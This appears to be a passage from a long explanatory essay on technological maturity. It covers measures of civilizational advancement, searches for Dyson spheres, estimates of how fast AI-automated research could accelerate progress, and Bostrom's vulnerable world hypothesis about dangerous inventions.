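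The simulation argument depends more on whether a computer can produce a conscious mind. It concludes that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilizations become able to run simulations containing conscious minds, almost none of those that are able choose to, or almost everyone with experiences like ours is simulated. If no one can ever make a conscious mind on a computer, the first is true, and the argument gives people no reason to suspect that they are simulated.

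## Measuring how advanced a civilization is

Bostrom doesn't explain how to tell how close a civilization is to technological maturity. Most proposed measures come from the search for other civilizations, and the best known is based on energy.

### The Kardashev scale

The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev sorted civilizations into three types in 1964, while he was estimating how powerful a radio transmitter they could build. Type I was roughly humanity's level at the time. Type II commands the energy of its star, and Type III the energy of its galaxy. The astronomer Carl Sagan later set the types exactly ten billion times apart and gave decimal ratings to civilizations between them. If *P* is a civilization's power in watts, its rating is

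*K* = (log₁₀ *P* − 6)/10.

In *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales*, Gurses (2026) estimates that the world's energy supply averaged 1.9 × 10¹³ watts in 2025. The base-10 logarithm of that is about 13.3, so humanity's *K* is about 0.73.

| Type | Kardashev's figure | Sagan's figure | Time to reach Sagan's figure at 2% growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
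| I | 4 × 10¹² watts | 10¹⁶ watts | About 310 years |
| II | 4 × 10²⁶ watts | 10²⁶ watts | About 1,500 years |
| III | 4 × 10³⁷ watts | 10³⁶ watts | About 2,600 years |

Humanity would need about 5 × 10¹² times as much power as it uses now to become Type II. If its power use grew by 2% a year, this would take about 1,500 years (ln(5 × 10¹²)/ln 1.02). Such calculations are not forecasts. Waste heat from a Type I civilization's 10¹⁶ watts would warm the Earth by about 6 degrees, so even Type I would probably require industry in space. At 2% growth, Type III would take about 2,600 years, but nobody could reach it that soon because our galaxy is about 100,000 light years across. *Starry Messages* (2010) mentions a proposed Type IV, which would include the whole visible universe, but the universe's accelerating expansion probably rules that out.

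The Kardashev scale ranks civilizations by energy use, so it leaves out most of the progress in computing. Humanity's *K* rose only from 0.65 to 0.73 between 1950 and 2025. By Gurses' figures, the energy a computer needs for one basic operation fell by a factor of about five trillion between ENIAC, a machine of the 1940s, and the supercomputer El Capitan. Humanity would have to increase its energy use by about the same factor to become a Type II civilization.

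### Information and size

Sagan also rated civilizations by how much information they store. He used the letter A for a million bits and each later letter for ten times as much as the one before, so Z stands for 10³¹ bits. He put humanity in 1973 at about H, or 10¹³ bits. Gurses' estimate of about 10²³ bits today would make humanity an R. But Sagan wanted to leave out duplicates, and many of today's bits are copies of the same films and photographs. Stored information also grows when astronomers catalogue more stars, which may not help anybody do anything new.

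In his book *Impossibility* (1998), the cosmologist John Barrow ranked civilizations by the smallest things they can manipulate. A Type I-minus civilization can manipulate objects the size of its members. The next types can manipulate genes, molecules, atoms, atomic nuclei and elementary particles, and the last, Type Omega-minus, can manipulate space and time. Barrow thought civilizations would work on smaller and smaller things because this takes far less energy than working on larger ones.

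Barrow's scale comes closer to measuring capability than Kardashev's does, but people disagree about how to apply it. Barrow thought humanity had only just begun to manipulate atoms, and Ćirković put it at roughly Type II-minus in 2015. Gurses puts it at Type VI-minus, because physicists can set the spin of a single electron to a value they choose. Humanity's rating depends on whether one success in a laboratory is enough. Physicists first moved single atoms into chosen positions in 1990, but nobody can build a chair that way. Drexler's proposed factories would be a huge advance, but they wouldn't move humanity up the scale as Gurses applies it.

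The top of the scale, Type Omega-minus, may also be unreachable. Gurses knows of no way a civilization could set the state of space and time as a computer sets a bit. If none exists, even a mature civilization would never reach that type.

### Efficiency

*Kardashev's Conundrum* (2026) objects that a civilization that wastes its energy gets the same *K* as one that uses the same power for sophisticated computing. Several people have tried to fix this. Ćirković and Robert Bradbury wanted to count the bits a civilization could process with its energy. Sharma multiplies a civilization's power by the share it spends on computing and by the operations its machines perform per joule. Gurovich proposed dividing the world's energy production by the rate of the calculations that secure currencies such as Bitcoin, but this would mostly measure how good people are at making one kind of chip.

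Gurses' own index is the most general of these. It counts "control operations", each of which sets one two-way feature of matter, such as a switch or the spin of an electron, to a chosen value. If each operation takes an energy *ε*, the efficiency rating is

*B* = (1/10) log₁₀(*ε*₀/*ε*),

where *ε*₀ is 2.6 × 10⁻²³ joules, Landauer's minimum at the temperature of empty space. *B* is zero at that minimum and negative for anything less efficient. A modern logic gate uses about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules per operation, counting losses in power stations, so its *B* is about −0.78. Gurses calls the distance from the minimum a "maturity gap" and adds *B* to *K* to get an overall rating, which is −0.05 for humanity's logic gates. From ENIAC to El Capitan the overall rating rose by 1.35, and only 6% of the rise came from greater energy use.

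The sum still favors big civilizations. A Type II civilization with today's logic gates would score 2 − 0.78, or 1.22, while a Type I civilization with gates as efficient as they could be would score at most 1. *B* alone is a better guide to technology, but it also gives odd results. Humanity's most efficient control operations happen in ribosomes, which Gurses includes because people can now write the genes that ribosomes follow. This credits people with an efficiency that evolution achieved billions of years ago. Gurses also points out that the index does not measure what people make, so a random pattern scores as highly as a working machine with the same number of chosen bits.

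*A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) considers other measures, such as how intelligent a civilization's machines are or how long its members live. It notes that life span might depend on how much a species values its individual members, and concludes that Kardashev's scale is crude but has "no obvious better replacement".

### Looking for waste heat

Astronomers have at least been able to use Kardashev's scale. A civilization that captured a star's light would have to get rid of nearly all that energy as heat, and Dyson suggested in 1960 that astronomers look for the infrared glow. A Dyson sphere is a structure that surrounds a star to collect its light. One around the Sun that radiated at 300 kelvin would have a radius about 1.7 times the Earth's distance from the Sun and would glow most brightly at a wavelength of about 10 micrometres, where ordinary stars are faint.

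Griffith, Wright and colleagues (2015), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, looked for whole galaxies with the infrared glow of waste heat. They surveyed about 100,000 galaxies using images from WISE, a space telescope that mapped the sky in infrared. The only earlier search of this kind in a peer-reviewed journal had covered 163. The 2015 study treated each galaxy as old stars plus waste heat. Dust also absorbs starlight and glows in the infrared, so this method overestimates any waste heat.

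Griffith and colleagues found no galaxy with enough infrared light for a civilization to be turning more than 85% of the galaxy's starlight into heat. Fifty had enough for more than 50%. The researchers presume that these fifty are ordinary galaxies full of dust and young stars, but they had not rigorously checked.

If no galaxy in a sample of 100,000 has such a civilization, then with 95% confidence fewer than about one galaxy in 33,000 does. This result is strong for civilizations that capture most of their galaxy's light, but much weaker for Type III civilizations in Sagan's sense, since 10³⁶ watts is only 2.5% of the light of a galaxy like the one Kardashev had in mind. In a dusty galaxy, the survey would not have distinguished that much waste heat from natural infrared light. Griffith and colleagues also assumed that the energy came from starlight. If a civilization made its own power,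 for example by fusion, they could rule out only amounts above 5.7 times the galaxy's starlight.

#### The seven candidates

Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024), in *Project Hephaistos*, checked about five million stars within 1,000 light years and named seven that seemed, for a while, as if they might have partial Dyson spheres. All were small red stars that seemed to give off far too much infrared light. Discs of debris can produce this extra light, but astronomers had never seen a suitable disc around an ordinary star of this type.

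The WISE images are so blurred at these wavelengths that a distant galaxy almost behind a star looks like part of the star. *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (2024) reported radio sources near three of the seven candidates, A, B and G. *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos* (Ren, Garrett and Siemion, 2025) showed that the source near G was a galaxy with an active black hole at its centre, and that the extra infrared light came from that galaxy. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and colleagues, 2026) found strong evidence that other objects were contaminating the light of B and C, weaker evidence for A, E and F, and no obvious sign of contamination for D.

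Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, used the James Webb Space Telescope to explain candidates D and E. Each star appears about one arcsecond from a galaxy, and the extra infrared light comes from the galaxy. Light from a Dyson sphere would have appeared much closer to the star, because the sphere would have been less than a hundredth of an arcsecond across. So background objects very probably explain five of the seven candidates, and Zackrisson and colleagues think faint, dusty galaxies could explain them all.

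They also explain why the 2024 team thought such coincidences would be rare. The team estimated that each star had about a 1.2 in 100,000 chance of having a suitable galaxy almost directly behind it, and so expected two or three coincidences among the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at the longer wavelengths. But WISE may have detected some of those stars only because of the galaxies behind them. Applied to all five million stars, the same chance gives about 60 coincidences. Other checks would have removed most of these, but a search through millions of stars can easily turn up a few misleading ones.

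#### What finding nothing means

If mature civilizations usually spread through their galaxies and capture most of the starlight, these searches are evidence that there are few of them nearby, but not evidence about whether technology has a ceiling or how many civilizations reach it and stay small. Some civilizations might also be hard to detect. Bostrom suggests that a civilization could save its energy for a colder universe, in which case it would emit little waste heat now. A civilization could also radiate its heat at a lower temperature than astronomers have looked for, but at 3 kelvin a Type II civilization would need a radiator about 15,000 times as wide as the Earth's orbit. Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar exploration, suggests that a civilization might effectively disappear as it moved up Barrow's scale, which is possible, but no observation could count against it.

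Even a real Dyson sphere would not show whether its builders had reached technological maturity. Gurses notes that astronomers could infer from its heat how much power the civilization used and how warm its radiators were, but not how much it achieved with each joule.

### Energy is not capability

Energy use measures the resources a civilization commands, whereas maturity depends on what it could do with them. A mature civilization of a million people who each used 10 kilowatts, about as much as an American uses today, would have a *K* of 0.40. Gurses estimates that humanity had the same rating in 3200 BC, around the time people invented writing. If the mature civilization spread across its galaxy, its *K* could rise above 3 without it inventing anything new.

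A civilization with crude technology could have a high rating too. People could become Type II with the solar cells and chips of 2025 if they could make enough of them. They would probably need self-replicating machines, so a very high *K* is evidence of skill in manufacturing, but it is little evidence of skill in medicine. A low *K* is little evidence of how advanced a civilization is.

Closeness to physical limits would track maturity better, because it doesn't depend on a civilization's size and has a definite end point. Humanity has reached about 95% of the limit for silicon solar cells, about 29% for lamps and about one three-millionth for chips. The ordinary average of these numbers is 41%, but their geometric mean, which gives equal weight to equal percentage improvements, is about 0.5%. Nobody knows which is the right way to combine them, or how much lamps should count compared with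 chips. The percentages also ignore how far the feasible maximum may be below each physical limit, and they leave out medicine and most other things people value, which have no known limit.

The conjecture is about which important abilities people will gain, so the best measure would be a list of those abilities, with a score for how close a civilization is to the feasible maximum in each. If Kauffman is right, nobody can write the full list, and if Deutsch is right, the list never ends, so progress couldn't be measured as a share of it. People could still agree on a partial list, such as the examples in Bostrom's 2013 paper, and check it every few decades. Having everything on that list wouldn't prove that a civilization was mature, because the list might leave out important abilities.

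## How fast AI-driven research could reach the ceiling

Bostrom's arguments allow tens of thousands of years for people to gain the remaining capabilities. Some researchers think AI could provide many of them in a few years. They expect AI systems to take over the work of improving AI, which would produce a large number of fast AI researchers who could then speed up every other field. People have studied the first step much more closely than the second.

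### A century of progress in a decade

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, estimates that human research effort grows by about 4% a year. The amount of thinking that AI systems can do has been growing about 25-fold a year, because companies install 2.5 times as much hardware for running AI each year, and better software lets the same hardware run about ten times as many copies of an equally good system. At that rate, AI would take less than a year and a half to go from 1% of the human research effort to matching it.

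Forethought estimates that research effort would have to rise about 600-fold to produce a century of ordinary progress in ten years. This allows for ideas getting harder to find and for researchers duplicating each other's work. Even in its conservative case, in which companies stop increasing the computing power they use to train AI, it expects effort to rise ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers. That would be enough for more than 300 years of progress.

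The cube-root rule, based on Bloom and colleagues' figures for the American economy, predicts slower progress. Under it, a century of 2% growth requires total research to reach about 380 times what people have done so far. Doing that in ten years would take a more than 5,000-fold rise in yearly effort, and a ten-million-fold rise would yield about 215 years of progress. That is still an enormous speed-up, so diminishing returns alone don't refute the argument.

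Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, made a similar prediction about biology and medicine in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He expected AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10, and called the result the "compressed 21st century".

A century of progress in a decade would put people only about 90 years ahead of where they might otherwise have been. The argument doesn't establish how high the ceiling is, so it is unclear whether that would bring them anywhere near it.

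### When AI improves AI

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a toy example to show that it might not. Suppose that one AI writes one research paper a month, and that after two papers the same computers can run two such AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If those two later doublings take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. If this second pattern continued forever, there would be infinitely many AIs after eight months.

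Eth and Davidson describe the difference with a number, *r*, which is how many times software doubles whenever the total research ever done on it doubles. If each doubling of software takes *m* times as much research as the last, then in the long run

*r* = ln 2 / ln *m*.

This gives about 0.63 for the fizzle and 1.7 for the explosion. Progress speeds up only if *r* is above 1.

Researchers can estimate *r* from past human research. Epoch AI's central estimate for image recognition is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its estimates are 0.8 for computer chess and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard kind of logic problem.

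Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) starts from the 1.4 for image recognition and adjusts it five times:

| Reason for the adjustment | *r* after it |
|---|---|
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve AI after training, for example with better prompts | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments would stop growing | 3 |
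| Researchers would lose the easy discoveries that come with ever larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Software will be closer to its limits by then | 1.2 |

Each of these adjustments is larger than the 0.2 that separates the result from a fizzle, so Forethought uses a wide range for *r*, from 0.4 to 3.6.

It then simulates an AI company replacing each of its human researchers with 30 AIs that each work 30 times as fast as a person. Computing power stays fixed, and software progress is initially about 8 times faster, with a range of 2 to 32. In about 60% of the simulations, a single year brings more than three years of AI progress at recent rates. In about 20%, it brings more than ten.

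At the median values, each doubling of software at first takes only about 3% less time than the one before. Most of the gain in a typical run therefore comes from the initial jump in speed, and little from the acceleration that follows. Forethought says the exact numbers are "obviously not to be trusted" and calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

### How much room AI has left

Software can't improve forever, so in Forethought's simulation *r* falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limit. If *r* starts at 1.2 and the limit is 11 orders of magnitude away, *r* drops below 1 before software has improved by two orders of magnitude, and progress slows from then on. The results therefore depend heavily on how far away the limit is.

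Forethought's publications give different figures for this distance. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) gives about 13 orders of magnitude in its summary and about 12 in its body. The paper's totals add up only with 12, so the 13 is probably a mistake. The simulation uses a range of 6 to 16.

All these figures come from comparing AI with people. By a rough estimate, a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations while a person grows up. As Forethought explains in its note on physical limits, an AI that took 10²⁹ operations to train would learn five orders of magnitude less efficiently than a person. People may be 4 to 10 orders of magnitude below the best possible learner, which would put the AI 9 to 15 below it, with a midpoint of 12. In the simulation, the first AI that can replace researchers takes about 10²⁸ operations to train, give or take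 a factor of a hundred. That makes it 2 to 6 orders of magnitude less efficient than a person, and adding the same 4 to 10 gives a total gap of 6 to 16, with a midpoint of 11.

So the central figures differ by only one order of magnitude, because a more wasteful first AI would have more room to improve. The range of 4 to 10, which Forethought got by multiplying several guesses, is far less certain. The largest guess is that brains learn from too little data. A brain has about 10¹⁴ connections but takes in only about 10⁹ pieces of information in 30 years. If a rule that works for language models also held for brains, a better-taught brain could reach the same ability with 4 or 5 orders of magnitude less computation. Forethought concedes that the rule might not hold for brains. The other guesses include gains from better teaching materials (3 to 300 times) and better learning algorithms (3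 to 30 times). The total came to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude, and Forethought cut the top to 10 because 14 seemed extreme and some of the gains might overlap.

Davidson and colleagues describe three feedback loops: AI could improve its own software, AI could design better chips, and robots could build more chip factories.

| Feedback loop | Main delay | Chance that it speeds up by itself | Room to grow |
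|---|---|---|---|
| Better AI software | About three months to train a new model | About 50% | About 12 orders of magnitude |
| Better chips | Months to refit factories, perhaps a year to replace the stock of chips | About 65% | About 6 |
| More chips | Years to build new factories | About 80% | About 5 on Earth, and 9 more with all the Sun's energy |

The probabilities don't account for human obstacles such as regulation, and Davidson and colleagues call the numbers very rough. The estimate of how much chips could improve assumes that engineers approach Landauer's limit, but ordinary circuits would probably fall far short of it. The last loop is the most likely to speed up, because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, but it is also the slowest.

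In one of their scenarios, software improves about a thousandfold very quickly and then stalls, and rapid progress resumes only much later, as new factories open. They also think it very unlikely that AI could go from human level to superintelligence within days, which in 2014 Bostrom considered possible. Each new generation of models would take months to train.

### What more thinking can't speed up

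Suppose that a tenth of the time a project takes can't be shortened. Even if everything else became instantaneous, the project would still take a tenth as long as before, so it could not go more than ten times faster. If a share *s* of the work stays at its old speed and the rest goes *k* times faster, the whole goes faster by a factor of

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*).

| Share that can't be speeded up | Rest goes 10 times faster | Rest goes 1,000 times faster | Rest takes no time |
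|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

A century of progress in a decade is a tenfold speed-up, so no field could achieve it if more than a tenth of its work had to take as long as it does now. In the earlier example of drug development, making design instant speeds up the whole process only 1.3 times.

Faster thinking would not speed up every part of AI research, because researchers would still have to wait for computers to run their experiments. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of models and the rest for experiments. But researchers can partly work around a shortage of computing power. In a survey that Forethought cites, AI researchers expected their progress to be 40% slower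 with a tenth of the computing power, whereas it would be 90% slower if it depended on computing power alone. Eth and Davidson add that more efficient software reduces the computing power that experiments need.

Data might also run short, though some researchers think better algorithms mostly help AI learn more from the data it has. Factories and power stations take years to build. *The Industrial Explosion*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, suggests that AI could first direct human workers, making manual labour much more productive before capable robots exist. These gains would soon reach a limit, because people can only work so efficiently.

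Governments could also slow AI progress. Eth and Davidson suggest that people might behave as they did during the COVID pandemic, adding restrictions when progress seemed too fast and lifting them when it seemed too slow. That might keep progress at a fairly steady rate even if the technology could advance much faster.

#### Can thinking replace experiments?

Forethought accepts that the need for experiments and equipment would slow research, but doubts that it would prevent a century of progress in a decade. Fast progress in fields that need few experiments, such as mathematics and computer science, could make up for slow progress in others. AIs could put the equivalent of millions of years of thought into designing the most informative experiments, and robots could later run many of them at once. To allow for the remaining delays, Forethought raises its estimate of the increase in research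 effort needed from 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold, which is still far less than the increase it expects.

That allowance works only if thinking can make up for missing experiments. Suppose research depends equally on thinking and laboratory work, and thinking grows 10,000-fold while the laboratories stay the same. If research effort is the square root of the product of thinking and laboratory work, it goes up 100-fold. If thinking and laboratory work are two stages that each take half the time, research goes at most twice as fast, however much thinking grows. Forethought's simulation uses a formula of the first kind, which Forethought calls an important assumption. Cunningham and colleagues describe an inconclusive study of how well human researchers can replace computing power in AI research.

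Economists describe the second case as a problem of weak links. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued in 2017 that essential tasks which are hard to improve may hold growth back, even if people become very good at everything else. If they are right, progress in mathematics can't make up for a standstill in medicine.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because companies have to build useful products from it and then reorganize their work around them. Slow adoption need not delay technological maturity, but they also argue that developers have to learn from use, which could delay it. Developers of self-driving cars, for example, needed experience on real roads and could gather it only as fast as safety allowed. If many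 technologies are like that, extra intelligence would help less than Forethought expects.

### How hard is each technology?

These arguments are about research in general, so they give little idea of when anyone could build a particular machine. In July 2026 Epoch AI complained that people had thought hard about how good AI might get, but that almost nobody had worked out how hard particular inventions would be. It quoted the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who expects AIs to develop near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology within a year or two of taking over AI research. Epoch AI finds it plausible that AI would improve very fast at that point, but doubts that a shortage of excellent workers is the only thing stopping people from building such machines now.

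Epoch AI proposes that researchers choose a technology, such as a self-replicating probe, and define it precisely. They would then state their assumptions about the AIs, for example that each can replace a remote worker and needs one powerful chip to run. From these, they would estimate how long the AIs would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need. They could change the assumptions to see how much it matters whether the AIs think a hundred times faster or control robots.

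Epoch AI argues that we can learn what a superintelligence could do, without predicting its abilities directly, by estimating what many AIs at the level of human experts could do. If a billion AIs as good as the best human experts could develop molecular nanotechnology within a few years, then a billion cleverer ones could too. But if the expert-level AIs could not, cleverer ones still might, because they could find a shortcut that the experts would miss. Such estimates can therefore give good evidence that a technology would arrive quickly, but only weak evidence that it would not.

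The one public example Epoch AI could think of is Damon Binder's work on energy. Binder designed a minimal solar power system that an economy with plenty of robot labour could build, and found that it could double in size in a matter of weeks. Starting at one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and doubling every three weeks, it would match humanity's present energy use in about ten months.

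The estimate suggests that energy might not hold back an automated economy for long. But it assumes that many capable robots already exist, and people already understand solar panels. A similar study of interstellar probes would have to include the time needed to invent parts that nobody has made, and most of the disagreement is about how long that would take.

Epoch AI also warns against using economic growth as a proxy for technological progress. Even if world output rose a hundredfold, people might still be unable to copy a mind onto a computer. In an automated economy, output could even be a misleading measure of technology because of how statisticians calculate it.

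### How much research AI does now

Forethought's simulations begin when AI can do all the research at an AI company, and no company has reached that point. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its AI system Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. Even if that 26% took no time, research and development would go at most 1.35 times as fast. If the share rose to 90%, it could go up to ten times as fast, so the growth of the share matters more than its present level.

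OpenAI announced in the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people choose what to work on. The company aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Both companies are reporting on their own products. Choosing what to work on may also be the hardest part of research to automate.

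Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would now keep accelerating even if companies stopped adding researchers and computing power. They measure AI progress with Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines the results of many tests. Progress would keep accelerating on its own if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since companies released AI agents that write software. Over ten points, research would become about 2.4 times as productive at 9% and four times as productive at 15%.

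So Cunningham and colleagues' best guess is that AI has not yet reached self-sustaining acceleration, but they note that the return has been rising and don't rule out AI reaching that point soon. Their figure of 9% is based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, and those reports may be wrong. Nobody outside the companies knows how much computing power they use to run AI as a researcher, and Cunningham and colleagues ask the companies to publish this.

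Even if acceleration began, it might not last. AI is probably best at improvements that are quick to check, such as making an existing program run faster. A program that runs at half its maximum speed can only double its speed. If AI training has two essential steps and AI improves only one of them, the other will eventually take up nearly all the computing power, just as the fixed tenth does in the earlier example. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up and then stalls until AI can also improve the other step.

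### From better AI to better everything

An intelligence explosion would begin in a field where research yields unusually large gains. If *r* is 1.2 for AI software, a thousand times as much research as people have ever done on it would improve it about 4,000-fold. In the American economy as a whole, *r* is only about a third by Bloom and colleagues' figures, so the same increase in research would make the economy ten times as productive. AI could therefore reach the limits of its own software while medicine, materials and transport still had most of their progress ahead of them.

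Skill at AI research might not carry over to other work either. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help improve AI from the broad ones that matter in the rest of the economy. AI might become superhuman at finding better algorithms, since it can check each attempt in minutes, without becoming nearly as good at running a hospital. There could then be an intelligence explosion inside AI companies with little effect elsewhere.

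Forethought argues that a century of progress could happen in a decade even if some fields are slow, because overall progress is an average. This argument doesn't help much with Bostrom's conjecture that people will gain *all* the important basic capabilities, since the time it takes to gain them all depends on the slowest field.

Technological maturity could come sooner, since it requires only that a civilization could quickly develop what it lacks. If the remaining work is mostly thinking, a civilization might be mature almost as soon as it builds superintelligent machines. Maturity would take longer if much of the work is waiting for results, though it would still come much sooner with those machines than without them.

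Some waits could be very long. A trial of a treatment meant to let people live for 500 years might show within a few years that it lowered the death rate among old people. But no researcher, however intelligent, could observe whether the treatment still worked after 400 years until 400 years had passed. Researchers might be able to predict the answer from a good enough model of the human body, but building one would take a great many experiments.

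## Does technological maturity bring security?

Bostrom thinks a civilization that reached technological maturity in an orderly way would probably have the worst dangers behind it. But his own vulnerable world hypothesis suggests that some inventions could stay dangerous forever, so even a mature civilization would have to live with them.

### Why Bostrom expects safety

In the 2013 paper, Bostrom gives four reasons why a civilization that matured with good prospects would be unlikely to ruin them later. It would have many self-sustaining settlements in space, so no disaster confined to one planet could kill everyone. It would have fewer dangerous technologies left to discover. Its members would be superintelligent, or have superintelligent advisers, so they could foresee dangers and act against many of them. They could also solve problems that need the whole civilization to cooperate.

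The argument about cooperation is conditional. If a mature civilization always decays without a "singleton", Bostrom's word for a single decision-making body at the top of the world order, then he would count any civilization without one as having matured in a flawed way. Every civilization that matured well would therefore have solved the problem of cooperation, but this follows from how he sorts possible futures and doesn't make cooperation any more likely. To find out whether maturity itself brings safety, we also have to count the civilizations that matured in a flawed way.

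Bostrom describes several of these cases. Humanity might split into competing factions on the way to maturity and never be able to reunite. The factions might fight, though he doubts a war would last forever, because a treaty or conquest would probably end it. Competition among machine intelligences might gradually destroy what people value. Colonists might burn up the resources of space in a race to claim them.

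Even a united civilization could meet hostile extraterrestrials or, if we live in a simulation, displease whoever is running it. Bostrom thinks such outsiders might be the main danger to a civilization that had matured well.

### The urn

In his 2019 paper, Bostrom compares inventing to pulling balls out of an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey balls are harmful or mixed, and a black ball by default destroys the civilization that draws it. People can't put a ball back. No civilization seems to have destroyed itself this way, which Bostrom attributes to luck. For example, an atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. He imagines what would have happened if anyone could have made one from glass, metal and a battery.

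Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless they sufficiently leave the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

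The semi-anarchic condition has three features. Governments can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes. No institution can reliably make countries cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. And people's motives vary widely. Many act out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

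A black ball could be dangerous even without anyone like that. A weapon that made it safe to strike first could tempt an ordinary government to start a war, and a profitable product that did a little harm each time could tempt billions of ordinary people. Scientists could also cause a disaster by mistake. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb to explode with the force of 6 million tons of TNT, but it exploded with the force of 15 million tons because they had wrongly assumed that one kind of lithium would not contribute.

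Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, though he doesn't claim it is true. Even a small chance per invention adds up. Suppose 1,000 important inventions remain, and each has an independent one in 1,000 chance of being a black ball. The chance that none of them is black is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of drawing at least one is about 63%. With 100 inventions it would be about 10%, and with 5,000 more than 99%.

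One could try to estimate the real rate from history. If people have made a million inventions without drawing a black ball, we can be 95% confident that the rate has been below three in a million, and at that rate another 1,000 inventions would carry at most a 0.3% risk of drawing one. But this estimate assumes that future inventions will be like past ones, and hardly any past inventor worked on anything like an artificial virus.

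### Antidotes and maps

Some defenders of rapid progress reply that one invention can make another safe. Cheap, quickly produced vaccines would protect people against engineered diseases, and people who lived far apart would be much less vulnerable to bombs that are easy to make. On this view, faster research makes the world safer because it shortens the wait for an antidote. Suppose that a black ball brings a 2% chance of disaster each year until somebody invents the antidote. The total chance of disaster is about 33% if that takes 20 years and about 10% if it takes five.

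The arithmetic is right, but speed doesn't help if an invention does its damage the first time anyone uses it. The argument also assumes that every black ball has an antidote. Harmless inventions vastly outnumber dangerous ones, as its defenders point out, but a million harmless inventions might include nothing that stops a particular bomb. The defenders also assume that a civilization with every possible technology would be safe, which is the point in dispute.

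Ćirković would rather find the black balls in advance and leave them in the urn. He expects critics to say that the space of technologies is too complicated to map. He replies that a good mechanic can repair a car without knowing all of its tens of thousands of parts, because the mechanic has a rough picture of what each group of parts does. Ćirković also notes that experts have often been wrong about what is impossible. The philosopher Auguste Comte, for example, thought that nobody would learn what distant stars are made of.

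The comparison with the mechanic is only partly convincing, because he learned his trade on cars that already existed. But scientists have occasionally spotted a danger before anyone could create it. In December 2024, 38 of them warned in *Science* about mirror bacteria, hypothetical cells made of mirror images of natural molecules. They feared that immune systems would fail to recognize such bacteria, and urged researchers not to make them.

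A map would also tell attackers where to look. Bostrom illustrates this problem with his story of the easy bomb. The physicist who discovers the bomb can't persuade his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, which spreads the secret. Mirror bacteria are a fairly easy case to warn people about, because making them would take great skill and probably at least ten years. Warning people about a recipe that anyone could follow would be much harder.

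### When the urn is empty

Bostrom is right that once people have made every important invention, they no longer face the large risk of unexpectedly inventing something that destroys civilization. But they will still know how to make everything they have invented, including any bombs that are easy to build.

A technologically mature civilization already has roughly the best defences it will ever have. Bostrom thinks of a vulnerability as a period that begins with a dangerous invention and ends when people can protect themselves at a reasonable cost. If no protective technology is possible, and people don't lose the dangerous one, the world "becomes permanently vulnerable". A mature civilization's safety therefore depends on whether the best defence beats the best attack, which may differ from one danger to another.

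Defence probably wins where weaknesses are limited in number and people can fix them. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe made an argument of this kind in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019). Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each have a probability *p* of finding any one of them. If the defenders repair every flaw they find, the attackers can use about 100*p*(1 − *p*). That is 9 flaws when *p* is 10%, 25 when it is 50%, and only one when it is 99%. Better tools on both sides therefore help attackers at first and defenders later, and a mature civilization would have the best tools possible.

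Explosions are different, because no wall can be strong enough to withstand a nuclear one. Splitting a kilogram of uranium releases about 8 × 10¹³ joules, over a million times the energy that holds a kilogram of diamond together. Engineers can't make chemical bonds much stronger, so even a mature civilization would have to stop anyone from building nuclear weapons, intercept them, or spread its people out.

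Disease is harder to judge. A mature civilization might redesign human bodies so that no natural virus could infect them, but an attacker would have equally good tools for designing viruses and would need to succeed only once.

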